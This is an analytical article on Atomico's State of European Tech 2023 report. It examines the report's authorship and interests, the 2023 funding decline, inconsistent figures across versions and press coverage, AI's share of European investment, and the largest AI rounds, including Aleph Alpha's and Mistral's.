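# State of European Tech 2023 on AI investment and the generative AI wave

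## The report, its author and its press coverage

State of European Tech is a yearly report on Europe's technology companies. It covers how much money they raise and from whom, how many people they employ, and how many are sold or listed on a stock market. Atomico, a venture capital firm in London, has published it every year since 2015 and keeps an archive of the series, *Embrace the past, shape the future* (2024). The ninth edition appeared on 28 November 2023, two days before the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release, and Atomico centred its presentation on AI. The firm filmed interviews with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and with the founders of Mistral, Aleph Alpha and DeepL, three European companies that work on language models. Most of the press coverage that day was about a fall of almost half in the money going to European startups.

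Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. A company usually raises it in a series of funding rounds, called seed, Series A, Series B and so on, which normally get larger as the company grows. Each round also sets a valuation, which is the price of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares. Atomico groups the earlier, smaller rounds into an early stage and the later, larger ones into a growth stage. A megaround is any round of $100 million or more.

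### Who makes it, and from what

Tom Wehmeier founded the report and leads it. He is a partner at Atomico and its head of intelligence. According to his profile on the firm's site, Atomico's *Tom Wehmeier*, his team supplies data for the firm's own decisions and for its conversations with founders and with the institutions that invest in its funds. Slush's *Tom Wehmeier* (2025) shows that he still held the post when he spoke at a startup conference in Helsinki late that year. When the firm made him a partner, it explained in Atomico's *Tom Wehmeier, master of KNOWLEDGE* (2017) that promoting Europe as a technology hub was only a small part of his work. His main job was to help the investment team judge particular deals, so he was also advising on investments in the market that the report measures for the public.

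Sarah Guemouri co-wrote the 2020 to 2022 editions with Wehmeier. The print version of Atomico's *State of European Tech 2023* (2023) credits ten Atomico staff, including Guemouri, as the team behind it. Its opening letter comes from "the report co-authors", but only Wehmeier signed it.

Four organisations sponsored the edition, and each contributed a foreword. *State of European Tech 2023* (2023), an announcement by the law firm Orrick, lists them as Orrick, HSBC Innovation Banking, Affinity and Slush. Orrick advises startups and their investors on deals, and HSBC Innovation Banking provides banking to both. Affinity sells software that investors use to track their contacts, and Slush runs the Helsinki conference. All four benefit when more money is invested in startups.

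Most of the numbers come from companies that sell data. Dealroom and Crunchbase keep databases of funding rounds, and PitchBook supplied valuations. Revelio Labs collects and standardizes public employment records, which lets Atomico count founders and workers. Atomico's *SOET community* (2023), the website's list of partners, includes S&P Global for listed companies, Preqin for private investment funds, Ravio for salaries, and the trade association Invest Europe. Atomico adds a survey of founders, investors, policymakers and employees. In 2023 it thanked a record number of participants and the "champions" who had passed the questionnaire around. Because the survey spread through the industry's own networks, its respondents aren't a random sample but people who already belong to the industry and care about it.

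The figure most newspapers reported was capital invested, the sum of the funding rounds. The notes to Atomico's *First Look 2023* (2023), a mid-year update that the firm presented in Berlin that June, exclude biotech, loans, grants and secondary transactions from this figure. In a secondary transaction, existing shareholders sell their shares and the company receives nothing. Other trackers exclude different things, so their totals for the same year can differ without any of them being wrong.

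### Atomico's interest

Atomico buys stakes in startups from Series A onwards, mainly in Europe, and in the report it asks for more funding for them. The foreword on the website reads, "European investors, both private and institutional, now need to plug this gap in funding" (Atomico, 2023). Venture capital firms mostly invest other people's money, including money from institutions such as pension funds and insurers, in return for fees and a share of the profits. If more institutions back European startups, Atomico has more money to manage, and the companies it has already invested in can more easily raise their next round at a good price. The firm has been open about its position, and in the 2017 announcement it called itself "relentless advocates" for European technology.

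Some of Atomico's holdings are AI companies. The foreword names nine of the more than 100 companies it has backed, including Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips. The nine do not include DeepL, a German translation company whose founder Atomico interviewed for the edition. Atomico had joined DeepL's funding round in January 2023, so the publisher owned part of a company that the edition presents as an example of European strength.

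Atomico's commercial interest does not make its deal counts wrong, and the firm published the most prominent number of 2023 even though it was bad news for its own business. The interest is easier to see in its choice of comparisons. European investment had collapsed since 2021 but was 18% higher than in 2020, while every other region was flat or down on 2020. Atomico gave both comparisons and dwelt on the growth. Sifted's *Atomico State of European Tech report 2023* (2023) likewise opened its list of takeaways by saying that the funding figures "aren't as grim as they first appear".

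### Funding from 2021 to 2023

In the report's executive summary, *Embrace risk, shape the future* (2023), Atomico expected European technology companies to raise about $45 billion that year. This was about 45% less than the $82 billion they raised in 2022 and 55% less than the record of just over $100 billion in 2021, but it would still be the third-highest annual total in Atomico's records.

Nearly all of the fall came from the growth stage. Early-stage investment held steady, but companies that had raised large sums in 2021 put off raising more, which would probably have meant accepting a lower valuation. Funds that normally trade listed shares had moved into private companies during the boom, mostly through very large rounds, and then largely withdrew. Wehmeier called them "tourist" funds in an interview with CNBC (2023), which named Tiger Global and Coatue as examples. Atomico counted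 just four new European investments by a selection of such funds in 2023. American investors of all kinds supplied 39% of growth-stage capital in 2021 and 25% in 2023.

Megarounds show the change most clearly. Atomico counted almost 200 in 2021, 163 in 2022, and 36 in the first nine months of 2023. The forewords compare the 36 with the 163 without mentioning that the 2023 figure covers only nine months. At the same pace, the full year would have brought 48, a drop of about 70% from 2022 rather than the 78% implied by the raw numbers.

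The $45 billion was a projection, made with a quarter of the year still uncounted. A year later Atomico had raised it to $47 billion, according to *Venture funding in Europe in 2024 fell to 45 billion says Atomico* (2024), which would make the fall from 2022 about 43%. Small corrections like this are ordinary, since deals are still being added to databases months after they close. The recovery took longer than the talk of "green shoots" in 2023 might have suggested. Investment in 2024 was again roughly $45 billion, and Atomico did not report a total close to that of 2022 until its November 2026 edition, when it gave a figure of $81 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026).

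### The coverage of 28 November 2023

Atomico's *Media* (2023), a page on its site, collects the headlines and opening lines of twelve press articles about the report. Seven of the headlines are about falling investment. The Financial Times wrote that funding "plunges by nearly half", Bloomberg reported that foreign investors were retreating from Europe's larger startups, and Forbes wrote that funding had slumped "again". The Times focused on Britain's position as the biggest destination for investment. A German article looked for hopeful trends, and a French one led with climate startups.

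Only one of the twelve articles, CNBC's, mentions AI in its headline or opening lines. It reports the fall in funding first, then calls AI "a bright spot". *European tech startup funding to fall to $45 billion in 2023*, the Reuters report by Mukherjee (2023), does not mention AI. It covers the fall in funding and Wehmeier's warning that more startups would lose their billion-dollar valuations when they next had to raise money.

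The technology press gave AI more space. ITPro mentioned it in the title of *European tech investment plummets despite AI interest* (2023), and Tech Monitor (2023) wrote of "cautious, AI-fuelled optimism". The Next Web, which is missing from Atomico's index, led on the finding that Europe had more AI workers than the United States. The specialist press also gave climate technology prominent coverage. Companies in carbon and energy, the category that includes most climate technology, took 27% of all capital invested, more than any other sector. TechCrunch put climate technology ahead of AI, and a summary of its article, markets.sh's *European Startup Funding Halves to $42 Billion in 2023* (2023), lists the "dominance of climate tech in funding" among the main points. Tech.eu's *European startup funding down more than half at $45B in 2023* (2023) also used the word "dominance" in a section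 heading.

Journalists treated the AI boom as a secondary story on the day of publication. Those who covered it focused on the megarounds, the seed rounds and the number of AI workers, and rarely mentioned AI's share of total investment.

Some of the coverage was careless with numbers. A second Tech.eu article, *The State of European Tech 2023* (2023), reported a "127 percent decline" in megarounds, which is impossible because a count cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The number of megarounds fell from 163 to 36, and the article reported the difference of 127 rounds as a percentage.

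### Two versions, two sets of figures

Other discrepancies started with Atomico. The report circulated as a long document laid out for print and as a website, and the two carry different figures for the same things. These are from the forewords:

| Figure | Print version | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in European investment from 2022 (Orrick's foreword) | around 38% | around 45% |
| AI workers, Europe against the United States | 108,000 against "87,00" | 120,000 against 112,000 |
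| AI companies' share of megarounds | 22% | 30% |
| Carbon and energy companies' share of capital | 30% | 27% |

The "87,00" is presumably missing a zero, which suggests that the print text is the earlier version and had not had its final proofreading. The wording also suggests that the print text came first. In print, Atomico wrote that the stock market listing of the chip designer Arm was "paving the way for others". In the website's foreword, Atomico replaced this optimism with the observation that the companies that listed afterwards "have not traded well".

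Investment fell by 45%, from $82 billion in 2022 to $45 billion in 2023. A 38% fall to $45 billion would mean a 2022 total of about $73 billion. The 38% figure in the print version also conflicts with a letter a few pages earlier, where Atomico describes 2023 as "little over half of 2022's levels".

The percentage in Orrick's foreword very likely came from the June update. In First Look, with data up to the middle of May, Atomico forecast $51 billion for 2023 against $83 billion in 2022. That is a fall of 38.6%, which The Next Web's *European startup funding to drop 38% in 2023* (2023) rounded down and Observer-Reporter's *European startup funding to drop a further 39% this year* (2023) rounded up. Tech.eu pointed to a slow July and August, and Atomico cut its forecast to $45 billion, but the old percentage seems to have stayed in the foreword. No one has published an explanation, but the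 figures match closely, and Orrick's announcement on launch day already gave 45%.

By then reporters had the incorrect 38% figure. Forbes gave $45 billion and a 38% fall in one sentence. Tech.eu printed $45 billion, $82 billion and 38% together. Its headline described a fall of more than half, which Tech.eu measured from 2022 when the correct base year was 2021. CNBC, ITPro and Tech Monitor gave the correct figure, 45%.

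TechCrunch's article first put European startup funding at $42 billion for 2023 and $85 billion for 2022. A copy of that version survives as the Lifeboat Foundation's *European startup funding halved to $42B in 2023, says Atomico* (2023). A later version, TechCrunch's *European startup funding halved to 45B in 2023 says Atomico* (2023), changes the 2023 figure to $45 billion but keeps $85 billion for 2022. Neither $42 billion nor $85 billion matches the published edition of the report, so they may come from another draft.

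Where the two versions disagree, the website is more reliable. Its 45% figure follows from the totals, and its 30% for megarounds fits the count given in both versions, 11 AI companies out of 36. But the website also has inconsistencies. Atomico's foreword says European investment was more than nine times the level of a decade earlier, while the executive summary says it was four times the level of 2014. Orrick's foreword still gives carbon and energy's share of the capital as about 30%, while Atomico's figure is 27%. The print figures also continued to circulate after the website went up, with Startups Magazine reporting that AI companies had raised 22% of Europe's megarounds.

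## Deal records: how much of Europe's investment went to AI

AI companies raised 17% of the money invested in European technology companies in 2023, the highest share Atomico had recorded. The share rose because total investment fell by almost half that year, while AI investment fell much less.

### How the count works

Atomico (2023) uses Dealroom's database of funding rounds, with a cut-off date of 30 September. Its charts of AI's share cover the nine months to that date. Atomico estimated full-year totals, such as the $45 billion, by assuming that investment would continue at the same pace for the rest of the year. European companies had therefore raised roughly $34 billion by the cut-off, three quarters of the full-year estimate. "Europe" means 50 countries, including the United Kingdom but not Israel.

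The exclusions from capital invested apply to AI companies too. Leaving out biotech probably removes some companies that use AI to develop drugs. Loans and grants are also left out. Of the two largest AI rounds on Atomico's list, $528 million and $500 million, one included debt and the other a grant, so only part of each belongs in the total.

The AI label applies to a whole company, so every dollar a labelled company raises counts as AI investment, whatever the money pays for. Companies that apply AI within a particular industry, such as energy or health, raised 38% of the AI money in the first seven months of the year. An energy company of this kind can count towards both AI's 17% and the 27% that Atomico reports for carbon and energy, so the two shares overlap. Atomico called sorting companies into categories "a hard task, and far from an exact science".

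Late additions to the database affect the AI figures too, because AI companies were especially common among small rounds, which are the slowest to become public. The 2023 count therefore probably misses some small AI rounds, though they would add little to the total amount invested.

### A record share of a smaller total

European AI investment reached a record $8.7 billion in 2022, about 11% of that year's $82 billion total. AI's 17% share of the $45 billion projected for 2023 comes to about $7.7 billion. AI investment was on course to fall by about 12%, and investment in all other technology companies by about 49%, from $73 billion to $37 billion. If AI companies had matched their 2022 total, their share would have been 19%.

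Atomico (2023) was more hopeful and wrote that AI investment might "come close to, or perhaps even surpass" the record. By its figures, AI companies had raised about $5.7 billion by the end of September, or $1.9 billion a quarter. To reach $8.7 billion, they needed $3 billion in the last quarter. A few large rounds would have been enough, though this was far above the quarterly average.

Atomico's claim that AI was "defying the broader downturn" is fair if it means that AI held up far better than everything else. AI's share of investment was a record, but up to September 2023 the excitement after ChatGPT had mostly kept the amount invested in European AI from collapsing rather than increased it.

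Atomico's claim that AI had consistently taken more than 10% of European investment over the previous five years does not fit its own totals. If the $8.7 billion that AI companies raised in 2022 was a record, they raised less than that in 2021, when total investment passed $100 billion, so their share that year must have been below 9%. On these figures, AI's share rose in both 2022 and 2023 while total investment fell.

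### The American figures and one $10 billion round

AI companies took 30% of investment in the United States, or about $27 billion by the end of September. This estimate takes three quarters of the $120 billion that Atomico expected American technology companies to raise over the full year, which is about $90 billion. The figures for generative AI imply almost the same total, since American generative AI companies had raised $16 billion, which Atomico put at 60% of American AI investment.

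A single deal, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, accounts for $10 billion of this AI investment. Atomico described it as an "extreme example" of how one or two outliers can affect the data. The last column below excludes the deal from both AI investment and total investment.

| January to September 2023 | Europe | United States | United States without OpenAI's round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology investment | $34 billion | $90 billion | $80 billion |
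| AI investment | $5.7 billion | $27 billion | $17 billion |
| AI's share of all investment | 17% | 30% | 21% |
| Generative AI investment | $0.6 billion | $16 billion | $6 billion |
| Generative AI's share of AI investment | 11% | 60% | 36% |

The shares in the first two columns and the $16 billion figure come from Atomico. The other amounts and the last column are calculated from these, with some rounding.

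Without the OpenAI round, the gap between the American and European shares shrinks from 13 percentage points to about four. Atomico wrote that the American share had almost doubled from earlier years, so it must have been around 15% or 16% before. OpenAI's round accounts for more than half of the rise.

It explains much less of the gap in generative AI. European generative AI companies raised about $600 million in nine months, up from $500 million in the whole of 2022. American companies raised $16 billion, up from $2 billion. Even without OpenAI, they raised $6 billion, three times the 2022 figure and about ten times the European total. Almost nine tenths of Europe's AI investment in 2023 went to companies outside generative AI, although most of the public discussion was about generative AI.

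European AI companies received almost $35 billion of investment over five years, while American ones received more than $130 billion, nearly four times as much. Across all of tech, American investment in 2023 was expected to be less than three times Europe's. Economic size explains little of the gap, because the 50 countries Atomico covers produced 21% of the world's output and the United States produced 25%.

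### Early rounds, growth rounds and megarounds

Atomico also calculated Europe's share of combined European and American AI investment. Europe's share of early-stage investment doubled from 16% in 2014 to 33% in 2023, while its share of growth-stage investment rose more slowly, from 10% to 16%.

Atomico concluded that Europe needed "deeper pools of capital" for companies that had outgrown their first investors. The gap between Europe's shares of early-stage (33%) and growth-stage (16%) AI investment supports this, but OpenAI's round exaggerates the gap. Without that round, Europe's growth-stage share would be about a quarter. The two shares also describe different companies, and a startup that first raised money in 2023 would normally need several years to reach the growth stage. Europe's high early-stage share could therefore lead to a higher growth-stage share later without any change in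 the supply of capital.

Atomico ranked AI as Europe's most popular category for rounds of $5 million or less. The report's text describes this as a ranking by number of rounds, but the chart's title describes it as a ranking by capital invested. A category with many tiny rounds could lead by number of rounds but not by capital invested.

AI companies in Europe had raised 11 megarounds by the end of September, compared with 37 for American ones. Those 11 were just over 30% of Europe's 36 megarounds. The print version gives the share as 22%, which would mean only eight.

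Megarounds show the same pattern as the amount invested. If the pace held, European AI companies would have raised about 15 megarounds in the full year, and Atomico expected the number to come close to the 2021 record. Yet in 2021, AI companies probably raised less than a tenth of Europe's almost 200 megarounds. Their share then roughly tripled because megarounds in other fields became much rarer.

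American AI rounds were also larger. The ten biggest in Europe totaled $2.5 billion, while the ten biggest in the United States totaled $14.2 billion. The nine American rounds other than OpenAI's averaged about $470 million, compared with $250 million for the European ten. No European AI company had yet raised a billion dollars in one round.

### What the 17% and the 11% refer to

Two percentages turn up repeatedly in the report and its coverage with different meanings.

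| Figure | What it describes | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | AI companies' share of European investment, 2023 | Atomico |
| 17% | Europe's share of all venture capital worldwide, 2023 | Orrick |
| 17% | Europe's share of AI investment worldwide (a misreading) | Sifted |
| Just under 11% | Share of European investment under the "AI theme", 2023 | Atomico, Orrick |
| 11% | Generative AI's share of European AI investment, 2023 | Atomico |

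AI's share of all European investment rose from 11% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. Sifted's *The top takeaways from Atomico’s State of European Tech report* (2023) misreads these figures as European startups' share of global AI investment. The caption of the article's chart describes them as AI's share of all investment within each region, and the 11% for 2022 matches $8.7 billion out of $82 billion, which confirms this reading.

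The mistake is hard to spot because it sounds plausible. Europe received about 18% of the combined AI investment in Europe and the United States. Its share of global AI investment was lower, because the global total also includes China and other countries. The same article reported that 29 companies had raised rounds of $100 million or more and seven had raised $250 million or more. The 29 includes only rounds between $100 million and $250 million, and adding the seven larger ones gives Atomico's total of 36.

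Orrick correctly used 17% for a different quantity, Europe's share of the global investment expected by Atomico. Atomico expected $45 billion in Europe, $120 billion in the United States, $48 billion in China and $45 billion elsewhere, for a total of $258 billion.

The law firm Orrick wrote in its foreword that AI and machine learning companies accounted for 11% of total investment in 2023. Atomico published both this figure and the seemingly contradictory 17%. In one chapter, it sorted companies into 12 sectors, such as health or software, and more than 75 themes. Each company has one sector but can have several themes, which are closer to the way a company might describe itself in a pitch. AI is one of the themes, and companies under it received "just under 11%" of all funding.

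The theme count implies about $5 billion of AI investment in 2023, while the 17% share implies $7.7 billion. Atomico did not reconcile the two figures. The theme probably covers fewer companies, perhaps leaving out some that use AI but describe themselves by the problem they solve. The 17% belongs to the same series as the 2022 figure of 11%, so those two can be compared. Comparing the 2022 figure with the theme's 11% for 2023 would wrongly suggest that AI's share had not changed.

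Orrick also wrote that AI attracted the second most capital, after carbon and energy. This ranking compares a theme with a sector, and a company can belong to both.

### AI's share after 2023

Atomico revised its total for 2023 up slightly to $47 billion. The 2025 edition then cut it to $43 billion, according to Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico’s State of European Tech report* (2025). If AI investment stayed at $7.7 billion, AI's share would stay between 16% and 18%.

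Changes in the labelling could matter more. The 2025 edition put climate technology at 32% of European investment in 2023, while the nearest figure in the original edition was 27%, for carbon and energy. This five-point difference for the same year is a reason not to rely on the exact AI share either.

The 2025 edition also put total investment at $41 billion for 2024 and a projected $44 billion for 2025, so the total had barely changed in three years. Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026), which the Dutch technology investor produced with Dealroom, meanwhile put European AI funding at a record $21.8 billion in 2025, 58% more than in 2024. AI's share of European venture funding was above 30%, double its level three years earlier. Unlike in 2023, the share grew because more money went to AI.

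The amounts in Prosus's report are inconsistent with Atomico's totals, even though both used Dealroom data. If Prosus's AI figure of $21.8 billion was a little over 30% of European venture funding, the total was around $70 billion, far above Atomico's $44 billion. Prosus must have counted kinds of funding or companies that Atomico leaves out. Dividing Prosus's AI figure by Atomico's total would give AI about half of the market, a share that neither of them reported.

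PitchBook, which keeps its own database, recorded a similar rise. AI took 36.9% of European venture investment in 2025, according to PitchBook figures reported in Raconteur's *Value of European VC deals masks volume decline*. *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026) put AI's share of the first quarter's €21.9 billion at 61.3%. That is about €13 billion in three months, more than Dealroom recorded for European AI in all of 2022. PitchBook had expected AI to reach 50% for the full year. However, deals above €25 million made up 79.2% of the quarter's value, and a few very large rounds can shift a quarterly share, as OpenAI's round did to the American share in 2023.

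The level of the share also depends on how broadly a database defines AI companies. *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports OECD figures that put AI at 30% of venture capital worldwide in 2022 and 61% in 2025. Atomico's numbers for 2022 imply about 11% in Europe and no more than about 16% in the United States. Investment in the rest of the world could hardly have been concentrated enough in AI to lift the global figure to 30%, so the OECD almost certainly counted more companies as AI. The 17% is therefore best compared with other figures from the same series. The direction of change, which is the same in all the databases, is more reliable than the level.

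The investment total that Tech.eu reported from the November 2026 edition was back near its 2022 level, but the mix of companies receiving the money had changed a great deal. AI companies received about a ninth of it in 2022. In *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (October 2026), Dina used Crunchbase data to credit AI companies with the recovery.

Europe's totals rose, but its position at the later stages did not improve. Prosus put late-stage AI investment in 2025 at $12 billion in Europe and $141 billion in the United States, which gives Europe 8% of the combined total. Atomico's growth stage is probably a broader category than Prosus's late stage, so the 8% is only roughly comparable with the earlier 16%. Still, Europe's strong early-stage share in 2023 had not led to a larger share of the big rounds by 2025. Foreign investors supplied more than half of the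 late-stage money that European AI startups raised.

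## The largest rounds: Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the others

A handful of companies raised much of Europe's AI funding in 2023, so the totals depend on whether their announced rounds were real and complete. Atomico listed ten of these rounds under the title "A selection of Europe's largest AI rounds of 2023", and Aleph Alpha appears twice in the list.

| Company | Country | Round | Amount | Business |
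|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conigital | UK | Series A | $528M | Driverless vehicles |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Series C | $500M | Language models for companies and governments |
| Builder.ai | UK | Series D | $250M | Tools for building apps |
| Helsing | Germany | Series B | $222M | Military AI |
| Quantexa | UK | Series E | $129M | Data analysis, for example to detect fraud |
| Accenta | France | Series A | $116M | Low-carbon heating and cooling of buildings |
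| Mistral | France | Seed | $113M | Language models |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Series B | $108M | As above |
| DeepL | Germany | Series B | $100M | Machine translation |
| Synthesia | UK | Series C | $89M | AI-generated video presenters |

Only Mistral and Aleph Alpha built foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products can run on. DeepL and Synthesia also train models, but for translation and video. The other companies apply AI to a particular industry or task. Mistral and Aleph Alpha together account for $721 million, a third of the money on the list, most of it Aleph Alpha's.

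### Checking the list

The ten amounts add up to $2.16 billion, but Atomico put Europe's ten largest AI rounds at $2.5 billion. Atomico also wrote that the list includes three rounds of more than half a billion dollars, but the list has only two of about that size. If Atomico left a third very large round off the published list, that would explain both discrepancies. Replacing Synthesia's round with one of $500 million would bring the total to just under $2.6 billion. But Atomico named no such round, and "three" may be a mistake.

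Some large rounds are certainly missing. Atomico counted 11 European AI megarounds up to the end of September, and at most eight of the entries can be among them, because Synthesia's round was too small and Aleph Alpha announced its larger one in November. One candidate is Poolside, which builds AI models for writing software. Tech.eu's *AI funding in H2 2023* (2026) reports that it raised a €117 million (about $127 million) seed round in August 2023. That is more than Mistral's $113 million, which Atomico called the largest seed round in European history. Poolside was an American company that moved to Paris that year, so Atomico may have counted it as American, which would leave the European record with Mistral.

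Conigital's $528 million is the largest amount on the list and the least reliable. It would be very large for a Series A, more than four times what Accenta raised at the same stage. Atomico did not name an investor or distinguish money promised from money paid, so the entry is not evidence that Conigital received it. Conigital is also missing from Tech.eu's list of the 15 largest AI deals in the second half of 2023, although Tech.eu may have dated the round earlier or classed the company under transport.

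### What Aleph Alpha actually raised

On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha (2023) announced a Series B of more than $500 million from a group that included Bosch, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Atomico lists the round as a Series C, but Atomico's *A word from Slush* (2023), the foreword on the website, calls it "one of Europe's largest Series B rounds ever".

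It was mostly not a funding round at all. In June 2024 the German journalist Thomas Knüwer questioned the total, and the following month the company confirmed a breakdown, which The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024) sets out:

| Part of the package | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of shares | €110M | 23% |
| Research funding | €300M | 64% |
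| Orders from customers | €60M | 13% |
| Total | €470M | 100% |

The research funding was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, according to *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024). The grant went to a separate research company, which belongs to a non-profit foundation and gives Aleph Alpha an exclusive licence to sell products based on its results. The orders were future revenue, and only the €110 million (about $118 million at the time) was venture capital.

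Atomico reported the full half-billion for Aleph Alpha, as did most of the press, even though Atomico's rules exclude grants. Three weeks before Atomico published, Aleph Alpha's press release had mentioned research money, advance purchases of licences and "commitments for joint business development", but it gave no amounts for any of them.

The $108 million entry looks like an earlier version of the same deal. On 30 June 2023, *German AI Startup Aleph Alpha to Get Backing from Intel, SAP* (Anishchuk, 2023) relayed a Handelsblatt report that Intel would lead a Series B of more than €100 million (about $109 million at that day's exchange rate), with SAP and Nvidia taking part. But Aleph Alpha turned down Intel's offer, according to people who spoke to Bergen, and of the three companies, only SAP is among the investors named in November. The company's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, would not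 discuss Intel but said he had preferred a deal that did not oblige Aleph Alpha to buy computing resources from its investors.

If a database recorded the June report as a completed Series B, it would then list the round announced in November as a Series C. This would explain both the extra entry and the wrong label. No one has confirmed this explanation, and records of the earlier deal differ. GTAI, Germany's trade promotion agency, lists a €150 million Series B with Intel, Nvidia and SAP. Still, a company that called its November round a Series B is unlikely to have closed another Series B a few months before.

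Replacing Aleph Alpha's two entries with one of $118 million cuts the list's total to about $1.67 billion and the foundation model companies' share from a third to about 14%. It also widens the gap with the United States, whose ten largest rounds came to 5.7 times the European total by Atomico's figures and about 8.5 times the corrected total. The second ratio is a little unfair because nobody has checked the American rounds in the same way. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic receive cloud computing from their backers as well as cash.

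The November package undermines Atomico's list more than its totals. AI's 17% share of European investment is based on data up to 30 September, so it should not include the package. It could include the doubtful $108 million, which would be only 2% of Europe's AI investment in those nine months but more than a sixth of the $0.6 billion that Atomico reported for generative AI.

Mistakes like this can stay in databases for years. In November 2026, Tech.eu still listed Aleph Alpha's round at €466 million and included it in a half-year total of €1.5 billion that supposedly excludes debt and grants. Counting only the equity in that round would lower the total to about €1.1 billion.

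### Aleph Alpha after the announcement

Andrulis, who had worked at Apple, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 with Samuel Weinbach, formerly of Deloitte. They released a model called Luminous in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *HPE, SAP back $500M+ funding round for language model developer Aleph Alpha* (2023), Luminous worked in five languages and by late 2023 came in three versions, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company offered European businesses and governments AI they could run under their own control, a selling point now usually called sovereign AI.

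Atomico treated Aleph Alpha as one of Europe's potential AI champions. In addition to the filmed interview, it printed a comment from Andrulis next to the funding figures. Andrulis said the challenge was choosing the right partners, "because it's about more than just money". His remark fits the later breakdown, in which more than three quarters of the package came as research funding and orders.

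Aleph Alpha was still small when it announced the package, with about 60 employees. Bergen reported that it had projected sales of €5.9 million for 2023 but made slightly less than €1 million. By September 2024 it had roughly 200 employees and about €20 million in annual recurring revenue, with at least 90% of its business in Germany.

By then Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the best models. Its new main product, PhariaAI, was software that helped organisations use AI models from any supplier. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. The company's home state of Baden-Württemberg was introducing PhariaAI for its civil servants, and part of the system ran on a model from Mistral.

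Andrulis blamed the cost of computing and the dominance of a few rich companies. The structure of the 2023 deal supports this explanation. Its €300 million in research funding, spread evenly over ten years, would be €30 million a year, which is little money for competing with OpenAI. But people close to the company described slow decisions, and some former employees said Andrulis had resisted pressure to sell abroad. Mistral faced the same American competitors and kept going, so the cost of computing can't be the whole explanation.

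In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, announced a plan to combine. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes the deal as an alliance, with €500 million in financing from the Schwarz Group. The Decoder called it a takeover and noted that Aleph Alpha had ousted its founder shortly before. Riehl's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), published by the Canadian news site BetaKit, also cites a source who said that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha.

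The two companies signed an agreement on 16 September 2026 and expected to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved. The combined company will be called Cohere, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Weinbach is to become its chief research officer. The German government plans to be a major customer, so Aleph Alpha's work may well continue, though not at an independent European company.

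According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Cohere announced on 29 October that it had received the first part of a round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars. Cohere did not disclose how much it had received, so the figure needs the same care as the 2023 package.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch had spent almost three years at Google DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix came from Meta. They raised a €105 million seed round within weeks of starting the company, before it had released a model, so investors had to judge it by the founders' record and plans.

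Atomico used Mistral to show that American companies' European laboratories were producing founders as well as employees. Mensch made the case for the company at the Slush conference that autumn. Maddyness' *If we had a shot every time AI was mentioned* (2023) reports that Mensch saw opportunities in health, education and energy, and that the founders considered an open-source approach the best way to compete with the Americans. Mistral would let anyone download and run some of its models, and would sell others.

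On 10 December, less than two weeks after Atomico's report, Mistral announced its next round, €385 million (about $415 million) at a valuation of almost $2 billion. École Polytechnique (2023), where two of the founders had studied, ranked it as Europe's second-largest AI fundraising, after Aleph Alpha's. But counting only money paid for shares, Mistral had raised three and a half times as much as Aleph Alpha.

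| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seed | €105M | – |
| December 2023 | Series A | €385M | Almost $2B |
| June 2024 | Series B | €600M | $6B |
| September 2025 | Series C | €1.7B | €11.7B |
| September 2026 | Series D | €3B | More than €21B |

The amounts match those given by Orrick (2026), which has advised Mistral since the company's founding, including on the seed round. At least one of the 11 European AI megarounds that Orrick's foreword cited as a sign of strength was raised by a client of the firm.

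The five rounds come to almost €5.8 billion. Mistral has also borrowed €723 million from seven banks to expand its computing infrastructure, according to Techzine. It develops models, runs a chatbot called Le Chat, and sells computing capacity alongside its software. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both appeal to customers who do not want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers, but only Mistral has kept its own models at the centre of its business. Mistral's chief financial officer told Reuters that the latest round made the company Europe's second most valuable private technology group (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*).

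In 2026, as in 2023, investors were paying for expected growth. Mistral's valuation of €21 billion shows that it could still raise money for the competition that Aleph Alpha had left two years earlier, but not that it is profitable or that its models match the best American ones.

### The other companies, and what a large round can predict

Builder.ai entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025, two years after raising its $250 million. A lender had seized most of its cash, and the company had revised its earlier sales figures sharply downward. Four of the others later raised more than they had in 2023. DeepL raised $300 million in May 2024, Synthesia $180 million in January 2025, Quantexa $175 million in March 2025 and Helsing €600 million in June 2025.

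The companies' order on the list did not predict these outcomes well. Aleph Alpha and Builder.ai had two of the three largest entries, while Mistral was seventh and Synthesia last. Nine companies are too few to establish a rule, and a bigger round may still help a company survive. But the amount raised mainly reflects how much a company plans to spend and how much investors will risk on it. It is a poor indicator of sales, as Aleph Alpha's first €1 million shows.

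Valuations might have been more informative. Aleph Alpha never disclosed one, but a source who had seen the terms told Knüwer that investors had paid about $100 million for roughly a fifth of the company, as The Decoder reported. This implied a value of $500 million to $625 million. A month later, investors valued Mistral at three to four times as much, although it was four years younger and had the smaller headline total. Valuations can be badly wrong too, especially when a company's sales figures are wrong, but these ranked the two companies correctly.

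### Europe's billion-dollar rounds

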